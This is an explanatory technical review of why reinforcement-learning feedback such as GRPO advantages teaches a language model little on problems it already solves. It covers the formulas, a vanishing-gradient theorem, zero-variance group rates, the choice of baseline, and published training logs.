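# Why training feedback teaches little when most outputs already succeed

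## How rewards and critiques teach a model, and what changes on easy tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes answers, a judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers use it above all for mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result. When a model gets nearly every answer to a problem right, the scores are nearly all the same, so an optimiser that compares them has little information to use. Whether and how a model can still learn from such problems became a busy research question in 2026.

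### Sampling, judging, updating

The model being trained is called the policy. It writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time according to probabilities it computes, so for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Training changes that distribution. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from it. Trainers usually draw several rollouts per prompt, often 8 or 16, and these form a group of size G.

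A program then checks each rollout, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. The program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and this score is the verifiable reward. The pass rate, p, is the probability that the current policy answers the prompt correctly. It can't be observed directly, but if six of the eight rollouts in a group pass, 0.75 is a rough estimate.

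The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the update to the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a given answer more probable, multiplied by a number for how good that answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

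The raw reward is a poor choice for that number. A reward of 1 means something different on a problem the policy solves nine times in ten than on one it solves once in a hundred, and a wrong answer with a score of 0 contributes nothing to the update. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, which represents the reward the policy could expect on this prompt. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse than the baseline the rollout did. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introductory course, includes a proof that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer. A good baseline does reduce noise, so updates computed from a handful of samples vary less around that average.

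The lemma behind this proof also implies that equal rewards teach the policy nothing on average, with or without a baseline. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, both correct, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1, so without a baseline each update makes the sampled answer more likely. In a toy model with a single adjustable parameter, the frequent answer pushes the parameter one way with a strength of 0.1, and the rare answer pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.9. Multiplying each strength by the answer's probability gives 0.09 for both, so the pushes cancel on average. Leaving out the baseline only adds noise to the updates.

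### The GRPO advantage in a group of eight

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the experiments on this question, takes its baseline from the group itself. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over all G rewards in the group. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the mean is k/G. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards disagree, is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out.

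Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and gets it right four times. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. With seven correct, the mean rises to 0.875 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33, so each success gets 0.125/0.33, or about +0.38, and the one failure gets about −2.65. With eight correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage of every rollout is 0.

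| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

Published figures can differ slightly from these because, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would give +0.35 and −2.47 in the seven-correct case.

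The advantages in a group always add up to zero. When seven answers succeed and one fails, the seven advantages of +0.38 balance the one of −2.65, and the update shifts probability from the wrong answer towards the right ones. When every answer is correct, there is no wrong answer to shift probability from. Removing the division by the standard deviation, the more disputed half of the formula, doesn't change this. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it, gives advantages of +0.125 and −0.875 when seven of eight answers are correct, but still gives 0 for every answer when all eight are.

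The proof in OpenAI's course requires a baseline that does not depend on the answer, but the group mean includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick show that including it only multiplies the advantage, before the division, by a constant (G − 1)/G compared with using a baseline taken from the other rollouts alone. For a group of eight, this constant is 7/8, which a slightly larger step size can offset.

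### All correct, all wrong, or all past a coarse check

A zero-variance group is a group of rollouts that all received the same reward. A problem is saturated when the policy's pass rate on it is close to 1. Saturation is a property of the policy and the problem together, while zero variance is a property of one sample of answers. The two usually occur together, but not always. At a pass rate of 95%, eight independent rollouts are all correct about two times in three, and at 99% they are all correct more than nine times in ten.

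Researchers also define saturation differently. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 answers per problem and treated a problem as saturated if more than 120 were correct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, kept problems on which all eight sampled answers were correct. That filter can admit less saturated problems, since one with a true pass rate of 80% would pass it about one time in six.

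Zero-variance groups can be all-correct or all-wrong, and the GRPO formula treats both kinds identically. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes them as two symmetric scenarios of a single failure and counts both in the rate it uses to monitor training. Both kinds use computing time and return no gradient, but a combined rate doesn't show how much of the waste comes from easy problems, and the two kinds need different responses. If all eight answers are wrong, the policy has no success to imitate, but a hint or an easier version of the problem might produce one, and the pass rate can rise by nearly the full range from 0 to 1. If all eight are right, the group contains no failure to move away from, and there is usually less room to improve. At a pass rate of 95%, the policy can gain at most five percentage points on that problem,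 so training on it is useful mainly if what the policy learns carries over to other problems.

The third situation looks like the all-correct one in the logs. Every answer passes, but the answers differ in ways the check does not detect. A solution may reach the right number through a faulty step, or a program may pass an incomplete set of tests but fail on other inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a pass/fail check cannot distinguish among answers that all meet its criterion. Learning depends on contrast, meaning differences in judged quality between answers to the same prompt. Because these answers do differ in quality, a fine-grained reward that grades steps or checklist items could in principle restore the contrast. It would produce much less contrast among eight equally good answers.

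Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter more as the pass rate rises. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, warns that near saturation small checker errors and incomplete code tests can dominate the remaining signal. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one correct answer in a hundred. At a pass rate of 50%, about one in a hundred of the answers it marks wrong is actually right. At 99%, about half are. In a group of eight with a single zero, the GRPO formula gives that zero an advantage of −2.65 whether or not the mark was deserved. So checker errors may account for some of the rare contrast in rewards on a saturated problem.

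### Learning from a written critique

A critique is a written assessment of an answer. Unlike a pass/fail mark, it can identify the step that went wrong and explain how to fix it. The optimiser still needs either a number or a text to imitate, so someone has to decide how to convert the critique into one of these.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to produce better answers for training. In the fullest version of the method, a critic model writes a critique that checks each answer step by step and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, which sets the reward. If no answer in the group is correct, the policy receives the question again with its failed answer and the critique, and writes a revision. The trainer scores the revisions, adds some of them to the group and computes advantages over the enlarged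 group. The text of the critique therefore affects the policy only through the revisions.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train models on the text of critiques. The student models act as agents, doing tasks such as changing airline bookings or shopping in a simulated online store. An expert model, larger than the student in most of the tests, reads the record of what the student did and labels every action right or wrong. For a wrong action, it also explains the mistake and supplies the action it would have taken. The training example keeps the mistake and adds a message that the action was incorrect. The student then learns to write the explanation and the correction. For a right action, the expert writes only the label, and the student learns to repeat the action, at a tenth of the weight.

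Both designs focus their feedback on failures. On tasks where the policy nearly always succeeds, Zhang and colleagues' revisions would rarely begin, and Zeng and colleagues' expert would have little to write. *ReCrit* (2026), a method for training models to respond well to criticism, also emphasizes failures, but less strongly. It gives a weight of 1.0 to correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 to keeping a right answer right, on the grounds that the latter is less informative. Such weights mostly reflect what researchers expect, although Zeng and colleagues chose theirs after trying several. They also found that leaving the correct actions in the training data helped, which is a first hint that successes have some value for training.

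A critic can also comment in detail on a correct answer. It could point out a lucky guess or unnecessary steps, and a reward based on those comments would distinguish between answers that a pass/fail check scores the same. Whether models learn much from this is an empirical question.

### Why the question has grown

Training problems can stop being useful as the policy improves, because it starts to solve every time what it once solved only some of the time. Kim and colleagues call this a new bottleneck for the whole approach. It can set in even before further training begins. They tested a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. The model solved 4,602 of them (about 61%) in more than 120 of 128 attempts, including 2,455 that it solved every time.

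The obvious response is to find harder problems, but Yang and colleagues note that good ones require substantial expert effort, reliable verification and careful control over the mix of problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a study of how to synthesise training problems, reports that ready-made ones are also getting harder to find because developers are running out of internet data. Asking a strong model for more is not enough either. In the same study, training on a strong model's variations of a hard problem worked no better than training on the best problems already in the collection.

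The formula supports the claim that a success carries little information about what to change when the policy was going to produce it anyway and the check scores it no higher than the other answers in its group. This is narrower than the general claim behind much of this work, that success on its own carries little information. When only one of eight answers is correct, that answer gets a weight of +2.65, equal in size to the weight on the single failure when seven are correct.

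Even the narrow version might mislead about real training. The formula describes one group at one step, and doesn't cover what differences a finer judgement would reveal among the correct answers or how much practice on one problem helps with another. Kim and colleagues also dispute that "saturated" means "exhausted". At a pass rate of 95%, the policy can still give wrong answers, and in their view the problem is that ordinary sampling rarely produces them.

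## Theory: how the spread of rewards limits learning

A trainer could avoid GRPO's zero advantages by picking a different baseline, but the average update from a prompt would still be close to zero when nearly all of the policy's answers earn the same reward, however high or low that reward is. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*.

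### A ceiling on the gradient

Call the expected reward on a prompt V. Its gradient, ∇V, is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise V fastest, and the length of the gradient measures how fast V would rise. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

L is the length of an answer in tokens. γ is the most that a small change in the network's parameters can move the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, at any point in any answer. σ is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the policy might write, not just the few in one group. Neither L nor γ depends on the rewards, so for a given network the ceiling falls as σ shrinks.

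The proof splits answers by whether their reward lies more than some distance c from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers beyond c have a combined probability of at most σ²/c², and they add at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers add at most 2Lγc. Setting c to σ^(2/3) turns these bounds into 4Lγσ^(2/3) and 2Lγσ^(2/3), which sum to 6Lγσ^(2/3).

The bound on the remaining answers relies on the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's logit equals the token's probability times how much choosing the token changes the expected reward. If every continuation leads to about the same reward, that change is close to zero for every token, so the logits barely change.

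For pass/fail rewards V is simply the pass rate p. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean square is also p, the variance is p − p², and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The gradient itself has an exact form here, which is more informative than the ceiling. Let C be the average direction that makes a correct answer more probable, and W the same for a wrong answer. Then ∇p = pC. Over all answers the directions cancel, so pC + (1 − p)W = 0, and combining the two equations gives

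∇p = p(1 − p)(C − W)

The length of C − W can't exceed 4Lγ, so as p nears 1 the gradient must shrink at least in proportion to the failure rate. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the theorem's upper bound falls only to about a third of its value, while p(1 − p) falls to a twenty-fifth. The theorem is more general because it covers any bounded reward, but for pass/fail checks the signal fades faster than the theorem implies.

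### Adam, supervised fine-tuning and the evidence

Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't compensate for a saturated prompt's tiny gradient, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the prompt's share stays as small as before. (If every prompt in the batch were saturated, Adam would take larger steps, but it would also enlarge the sampling noise.) A higher learning rate has the same drawback. Razin and colleagues tried rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default on three text-generation datasets, and every one lowered the training reward.

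Supervised fine-tuning avoids this limit because it raises the log-probability of a reference answer, whether or not the policy already produces good answers. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so an improbable reference answer still gets a strong update. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that the time reinforcement learning needs to correct a wrong answer grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while the time supervised fine-tuning needs grows no faster than log(1/σ).

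Fine-tuning on correct answers helps much less on easy problems. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that fine-tuning a policy on its own correct answers follows the gradient of log p, where p is the pass rate. This gradient equals ∇p/p, so dividing by p multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by 100 when p is 0.01, but only by about 1.01 when p is 0.99. A reference answer from another source could still produce a sizeable update, but it would push the policy towards a particular text on a problem it already gets right.

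The experiments of Razin and colleagues mostly concerned prompts with low rewards, so we also can't learn much from them about easy problems. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the small pretrained model's average score was about 0.11. It was 0.10 after reinforcement learning and 0.49 after supervised fine-tuning. Vanishing gradients could explain this result, but so could a failure to sample good answers. To rule out the second explanation, they also built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made hardly any progress on examples whose correct label the pretrained model almost never chose.

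In one variant of that test, the wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so training started from a fairly high reward. The result was the same, but the policy was still choosing the wrong label nearly every time. When comparing datasets, Razin and colleagues left out prompts with an average reward above 0.9 because they considered a small spread a problem only if the reward isn't already high. Their theorem therefore applies to saturated prompts, but their evidence of harm doesn't cover them.

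### How often a group has no spread

A group of G rollouts is all-correct with probability p^G and all-wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
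| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

At pass rates of 0.9 and above, practically all groups with no spread in reward are all-correct. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the pass rate at which half of all groups have no spread. For groups of eight it is 0.083 and, because the formula is symmetric, also 0.917. Their experiments concern policies whose pass rate falls towards the lower threshold. Larger groups help, and with 16 rollouts the upper threshold rises to about 0.958. But at a pass rate of 0.99, even all 64 rollouts in a group get the same reward more often than not.

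Putting a dataset's average pass rate into this formula is a mistake because it can underestimate the share of zero-variance groups. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, point out that the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex, meaning it sags in the middle and rises towards both ends. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex curve over varied pass rates is at least as high as the curve at the average pass rate. Suppose the policy always solves half the problems and solves the other half 80% of the time. The average pass rate is 0.9, for which the table gives a zero-variance share of 43% at G = 8, but the true share is 58%.

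Nie and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The average pass rate was 0.325, which predicts a zero-variance share of 0.56 for groups of two. The share they calculated from the individual pass rates was 0.90, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. Most of the zero-variance groups were therefore all-wrong, but the average also underestimates the share of all-correct groups. It predicts 11%, and the problems the model always solved account for twice that. Estimating pass rates from only a few attempts would exaggerate the gap, since a problem with a true pass rate of 0.9 would often be recorded as 1.

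### What a different baseline can change

GRPO gets exactly zero learning signal from all-correct groups because of its baseline. Separately, ∇p shrinks as the success rate p nears 1, and this doesn't depend on the baseline.

Davis and Recht supply a rule for working out average updates. Take one rollout, and let s be the number of correct answers among the other G − 1. The trainer multiplies the rollout's update by one weight if it is correct and by another if it is wrong, and both weights may depend on s. The average update is then ∇p times the average difference between the two weights. With the group mean as baseline and no division by the standard deviation, a correct rollout gets 1 − (s + 1)/G and a wrong one gets −s/G. The difference is 1 − 1/G for every value of s, so the average update is

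(1 − 1/G)∇p

For a group of eight, the average update is 7/8 of the true gradient, a constant that Bay and Yearick derived by a different method. Groups that produce zero update therefore don't weaken the average beyond that small factor. At a pass rate of 0.99, the entire average update comes from the 8% of groups that contain a failure.

If a fixed baseline b replaces the group mean, the difference between the weights becomes 1 and the average update is ∇p. All-correct groups can then contribute. They occur with probability p^G, each answer in them has an advantage of 1 − b, and the average direction of a correct answer is ∇p/p, so together they supply (1 − b)p^(G−1)∇p. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, that is 93% of the average update if the baseline is 0, 47% if it is 0.5, and none of it if it is 1. Changing the baseline changes how much each group contributes to the update, but the rewards are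 the same, so they give no more information about which answers fail.

A rough measure of the noise is the average squared advantage, which reflects how strongly individual answers affect the parameters. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, it is always 0.25. With the group mean as the baseline, it is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, which is less than 0.01 at p = 0.99. The average step is about the same in both cases, but the individual updates are much larger with the fixed baseline, and most of them have to cancel out over many groups.

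Nie and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline, although this analysis suggests it is a poor choice for easy problems. Their baseline gives a correct answer an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, and in groups of four it trained a far more accurate model than the group mean did. They argue that training depends on getting some update from every group, not on the size of the average update. At a pass rate of 0.25, the average update is 1.43∇p for the normalised group-mean method and only 1.02∇p for a third method, which gives each answer in a zero-variance group an advantage of plus or minus 1/G. The third method still trained the better model. This result is a real difficulty for an account based on averages alone. However, their model failed much more often than it succeeded, and making failures less likely in an all-wrong group is different from making successes more likely in an all-correct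 one.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the advantages of rare failures. If one of 16 answers is wrong, the mean reward is 15/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The division changes the failure's advantage from −0.94 to about −3.9, and each success gets +0.26. In general, a lone failure in a group of G answers gets −√(G − 1). For a very large group with success rate p, Kim and colleagues give a failure's advantage as −√(p/(1 − p)), which grows in size without limit as p nears 1, but in a finite group its size can't exceed √(G − 1).

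This does less for saturated problems than one would expect from the large number, because most of their groups contain no wrong answer whose effect it could enlarge. The table gives the average update for groups of eight as a share of its size at a pass rate of 0.5, with C − W, the difference between the directions of right and wrong answers, held constant across pass rates.

| Pass rate | Group mean only | Group mean and division |
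|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 6% |

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the groups that do produce an update, which are those with both correct and wrong answers. On an easy prompt, excluding the all-correct groups lowers the average group mean. With a pass rate of p = 0.99 and a group size of G = 8, the mean of a mixed group averages 0.87, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.87, where the true pass rate would give −0.99. On average, wrong answers in mixed groups get too small a penalty on any prompt with a pass rate above 1/2, and correct answers get too little credit on hard prompts.

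Whether this biases training depends on which groups one counts. Yang, Chen and colleagues state that the error disappears when all groups are included. In the example, the advantages are too high by 0.12 on average in the 8% of groups that are mixed. In the other 92%, every answer gets 0 where the true pass rate would give +0.01. Weighted by their share of groups, the two errors cancel. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that throwing away the silent groups after sampling changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

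Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error within mixed groups, because the standard deviation is computed from the same selected sample. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that the normalised advantage of correct answers is too high on average for very easy prompts, those with a pass rate above (G − 1)/G. At a pass rate of 0.99, a correct answer should get +0.10 and an incorrect one −9.95. In a group with seven correct answers out of eight, they get +0.38 and −2.65.

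### The objective behind the formula

In Davis and Recht's analysis, the choice of advantage determines which function of the pass rate p training aims to raise. With plain rewards, that function is p itself. With GRPO in very large groups, it is 2 arcsin √p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the same factor that dividing by the standard deviation introduces.

The arcsine curve is steep at both ends, so raising a pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about three times as much to it as raising one from 0.50 to 0.54. In theory, GRPO therefore gives extra weight to improving on problems that are nearly solved, but small groups undo much of this. Okonkwo and colleagues derive the average update for a finite group and find that it matches the arcsine objective over the middle range of pass rates but falls off near 0 and 1. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.99, their formula gives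 about a quarter of the update that the arcsine objective would give.

A trainer could instead divide by the variance, which would correspond to raising the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In a very large group, this would cancel the factor p(1 − p) completely. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. For a single question, the solution is always to answer correctly every time, and a flexible enough model could do that on every question at once. The choice matters when questions compete for the model's capacity or for training time, and its practical effects are then hard to predict.

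### Whether a pass rate of one half is best

Many training methods aim for problems that the policy solves half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists four reasons: at a pass rate of p = 0.5, the outcome of each attempt is least predictable, a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures, the advantages have the most energy, and a group contains the most pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Eight rollouts yield an average of 14 such pairs at p = 0.5 and about half a pair at p = 0.99. The four reasons overlap, since each depends on how evenly the attempts divide between successes and failures.

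*Rate or Fate?* (2026) instead calculates how far one GRPO step moves the pass rate and finds that the change is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). The exponent follows from the formulas above. The gradient contributes one factor of p(1 − p), the effect of the step on the pass rate contributes another, and dividing by the standard deviation lowers the exponent from 2 to 3/2. By this formula, a step at a pass rate of 0.99 moves it less than 1% as far as a step at 0.5.

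A well-known result from outside language modelling puts the optimal success rate much higher. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that sorts stimuli into two classes, such as dots drifting left or right. The learner bases each decision on the true strength of the evidence plus Gaussian noise, and learns by reducing that noise through gradient descent on the error rate. Less noise hardly helps when the evidence is very weak, or when it is so strong that the learner is right anyway. Reducing the noise lowers the error rate most when the strength of the evidence equals one standard deviation of the noise, where the learner is right 84% of the time.

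The number depends on the assumptions. Wilson and colleagues get 82% for noise with a Laplacian distribution and 75% for a Cauchy distribution, and they leave training in batches and tasks with more than two categories to later work. Guessing between two classes would give a pass rate of 50%, but a model that solves a maths problem half the time is doing far better than guessing, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. One of their simulated learners updated on the reward minus the expected reward, much as GRPO does, and the theory described its learning well too, so the use of rewards doesn't explain the difference between the cases. The result does show that more failures aren't always better. Another of their learners, the Perceptron, changes only when it makes a mistake, and it still learned fastest with about 16% errors.

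For language models, changing the pass rate may make little difference near the optimum. Kim and colleagues set the pass rate by starting the policy partway through a failed solution. Training at targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 produced average scores of 44.2%, 44.5% and 43.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 40.6% before training.

The best pass rate also depends on what the developer wants. If at least one of k attempts must succeed, a measure known as pass@k, Okonkwo and colleagues calculate that prompts with a pass rate of 1/(2k) matter most, which is 0.5 for a single attempt and about 0.06 for eight. If all k attempts must succeed, the best pass rate is 1 − 1/(2k), or about 0.94 for eight attempts. Nearly solved problems are therefore the most useful for a developer who needs reliability, even though about 60% of groups of eight are all correct at that pass rate.

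Experiments with pass@k also indicate that training on easy problems is a poor way to widen what a policy can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on hard subsets raised pass@128 while training on easy ones lowered it, although policies trained only on hard problems gradually forgot easy ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to updates that continue after a policy can already solve a problem now and then. By that point, the policy will almost surely solve it within a few hundred attempts, so further updates can't add to pass@k for large k, but they still concentrate the policy's probability on fewer answers. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

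Even for a fixed goal, the pass rate determines the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient but not C − W, which depends on how the right answers differ from the wrong ones. A model could have a pass rate of 0.9 on each of two problems but fail one through slips in arithmetic and the other through a mistaken method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) set aside zero-variance groups, followed individual problems within each band of difficulty, and found that problems in the same band could affect learning very differently.

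## Training logs: how often all answers to a prompt succeed

In published training runs, about 30% to 80% of groups had the same reward for every answer, so GRPO gave the model nothing to learn from them. Easy problems account for only some of these groups, and in all five maths runs in the table below, more groups were all wrong than all correct.

### Maths runs

Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. All four answers were correct in only 14.5% of the groups and wrong in 54.75%, so 69% of the groups had no spread in scores. The log comes from a single run of a method that raised average accuracy over seven runs from 25.5% to only 28.4%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since He and colleagues measured 66% on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5-3B, an older model a third of the size. Some of the failures may have come from badly formatted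 or truncated answers rather than hard problems.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) report more typical logs in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, a study of reusing old rollouts. As a baseline, they trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base with ordinary GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems. Each step used 256 problems with eight answers each, and the table gives averages over the first 200 steps. Its last row comes from He and colleagues.

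| Model and training problems | Group size | All-correct | All-wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 4 | 14.5% | 54.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DeepScaleR | 8 | 4.8% | 61.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeepScaleR | 8 | 8.6% | 47.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepScaleR | 8 | 21.1% | 30.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 8 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

On DeepScaleR, all-correct groups make up 7% of the zero-variance groups for the smallest model and 41% for the largest. Much stronger models would probably waste more rollouts on easy problems than on hard ones, unless developers gave them harder data. The table doesn't show whether this is true, because its largest model has only nine billion parameters.

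Selecting problems of medium difficulty in advance didn't ensure mixed groups for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He and colleagues chose training problems that this same model solved 30–50% of the time. At those pass rates, at most 6% of groups of eight answers should be all correct or all wrong, but 40% were. Improvement during training could explain the all-correct groups, but hardly the all-wrong ones. The difficulty estimates may have been rough, or the model may have been run with different settings when the problems were chosen.

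Problems labeled "easy" can still provide most of the training signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracks 901 prompts, which an earlier study had sorted by difficulty, through five GRPO runs. A filter for zero-variance groups discarded "unlearnable" prompts 68.2% of the times they appeared, "learnable" prompts 53.2% of the time and "easy" prompts only 21.3% of the time. The easy prompts were not saturated, and they made up 586 of the 901, so they supplied nearly four fifths of the groups that produced an update, assuming that all prompts appeared about equally often.

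### Tool-calling runs

Tool calling, in which a model writes commands for other software to carry out, has the highest shares of zero-variance prompts. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on single requests and Qwen3-4B on longer conversations. In both cases, about 20% of prompts produced rollouts with different rewards.

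This was after Liu and colleagues had filtered the prompts. For single requests, they removed prompts that a partly trained model got right on both of two attempts or wrong on both. For conversations, they removed prompts that a stronger model failed in all eight attempts but kept those it always solved, so this second filter tilted the data towards easy prompts.

During most of training, if all of a prompt's rollouts succeeded in one pass through the data, the chance that they would all succeed in the next pass was above 80% for single requests and above 90% for conversations. With eight rollouts per prompt and a stable pass rate, those chances correspond to pass rates of about 97% and 99%, so most of these prompts were close to saturated.

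The form of the answers may also contribute, because a correct tool call has to match a reference, which leaves little room for variation. Liu and colleagues found that the policy's choice of tokens varied much less in the tool calls than in the reasoning before them.

### How the shares change during a run

The share of prompts whose answers are all correct normally grows when training works. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system that filters out groups of answers with identical rewards, reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy rose steadily. Each batch therefore contained fewer and fewer prompts that could produce an update.

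Yoo and colleagues also tested their models on 5,000 of the problems before training. For the 4B model, no groups were all-correct and 49.5% were all-wrong. Over the first 200 steps of training, an average of 21.1% were all-correct and 30.1% were all-wrong. The share of mixed groups hardly differed, at 50.5% before training and 48.8% during it. Many problems had gone from too hard to too easy, but a log that combined the two kinds of zero-variance group would have shown little change.

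The 200 steps cover only about one and a quarter passes through the data, so most of the all-correct groups came from problems the policy had not yet trained on. The policy had become better at such problems in general, or at least at giving answers in the required format.

Other logs show the share of zero-variance groups rising but don't separate all-correct groups from all-wrong ones. In a run on MATH with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a rise from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. All-wrong groups usually become rarer as a policy improves, so all-correct groups probably account for the increase. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained agents to operate phone apps and found that the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. They attribute this to the policy becoming more predictable, which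 makes both uniform success and uniform failure common.

Training batches contain different problems at different times, which makes changes in these shares harder to interpret. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing successive versions of a policy on a fixed set of maths problems. Training on maths lowered the all-wrong share from 20.3% to 11.7%, and the all-correct share grew. Training on instruction following raised the all-wrong share on the same problems to 64.1%, and all-correct groups nearly disappeared. A solved problem can therefore become unsolved again when training moves to something else, and a trainer who had stopped sampling it wouldn't notice.

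### The Advantage Collapse Rate

The Advantage Collapse Rate, a diagnostic from He and colleagues, is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have zero or near-zero variance. The trainer calculates the standard deviation of each group's rewards and counts the group as collapsed if the result is below a threshold, typically one millionth. If three of eight groups have collapsed, the rate is 0.375. GRPO already calculates the standard deviations, so the diagnostic adds almost no computation.

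To test it, He and colleagues compared 245 training configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the rate over the first 100 steps and correlated it with final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The correlation was −0.785, so the early rate accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. According to the fitted line, a run with an early rate of 0.6 would finish about 12 percentage points below one with a rate of 0.2.

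He and colleagues conclude that the collapse rate predicts stagnation, but final accuracy also depends on how good the model was at the start. Small models tend to have high collapse rates and low final scores, which would produce a correlation even if collapse did no harm. The paper's main experiments trained six Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on the same 500 problems, so we can look at improvement instead of final accuracy.

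| Model | Collapse rate | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.45 | 6.8% | 24.6% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 31.8% | 58.6% | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 28.0% | 36.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 63.0% | 68.9% | 5.9 |
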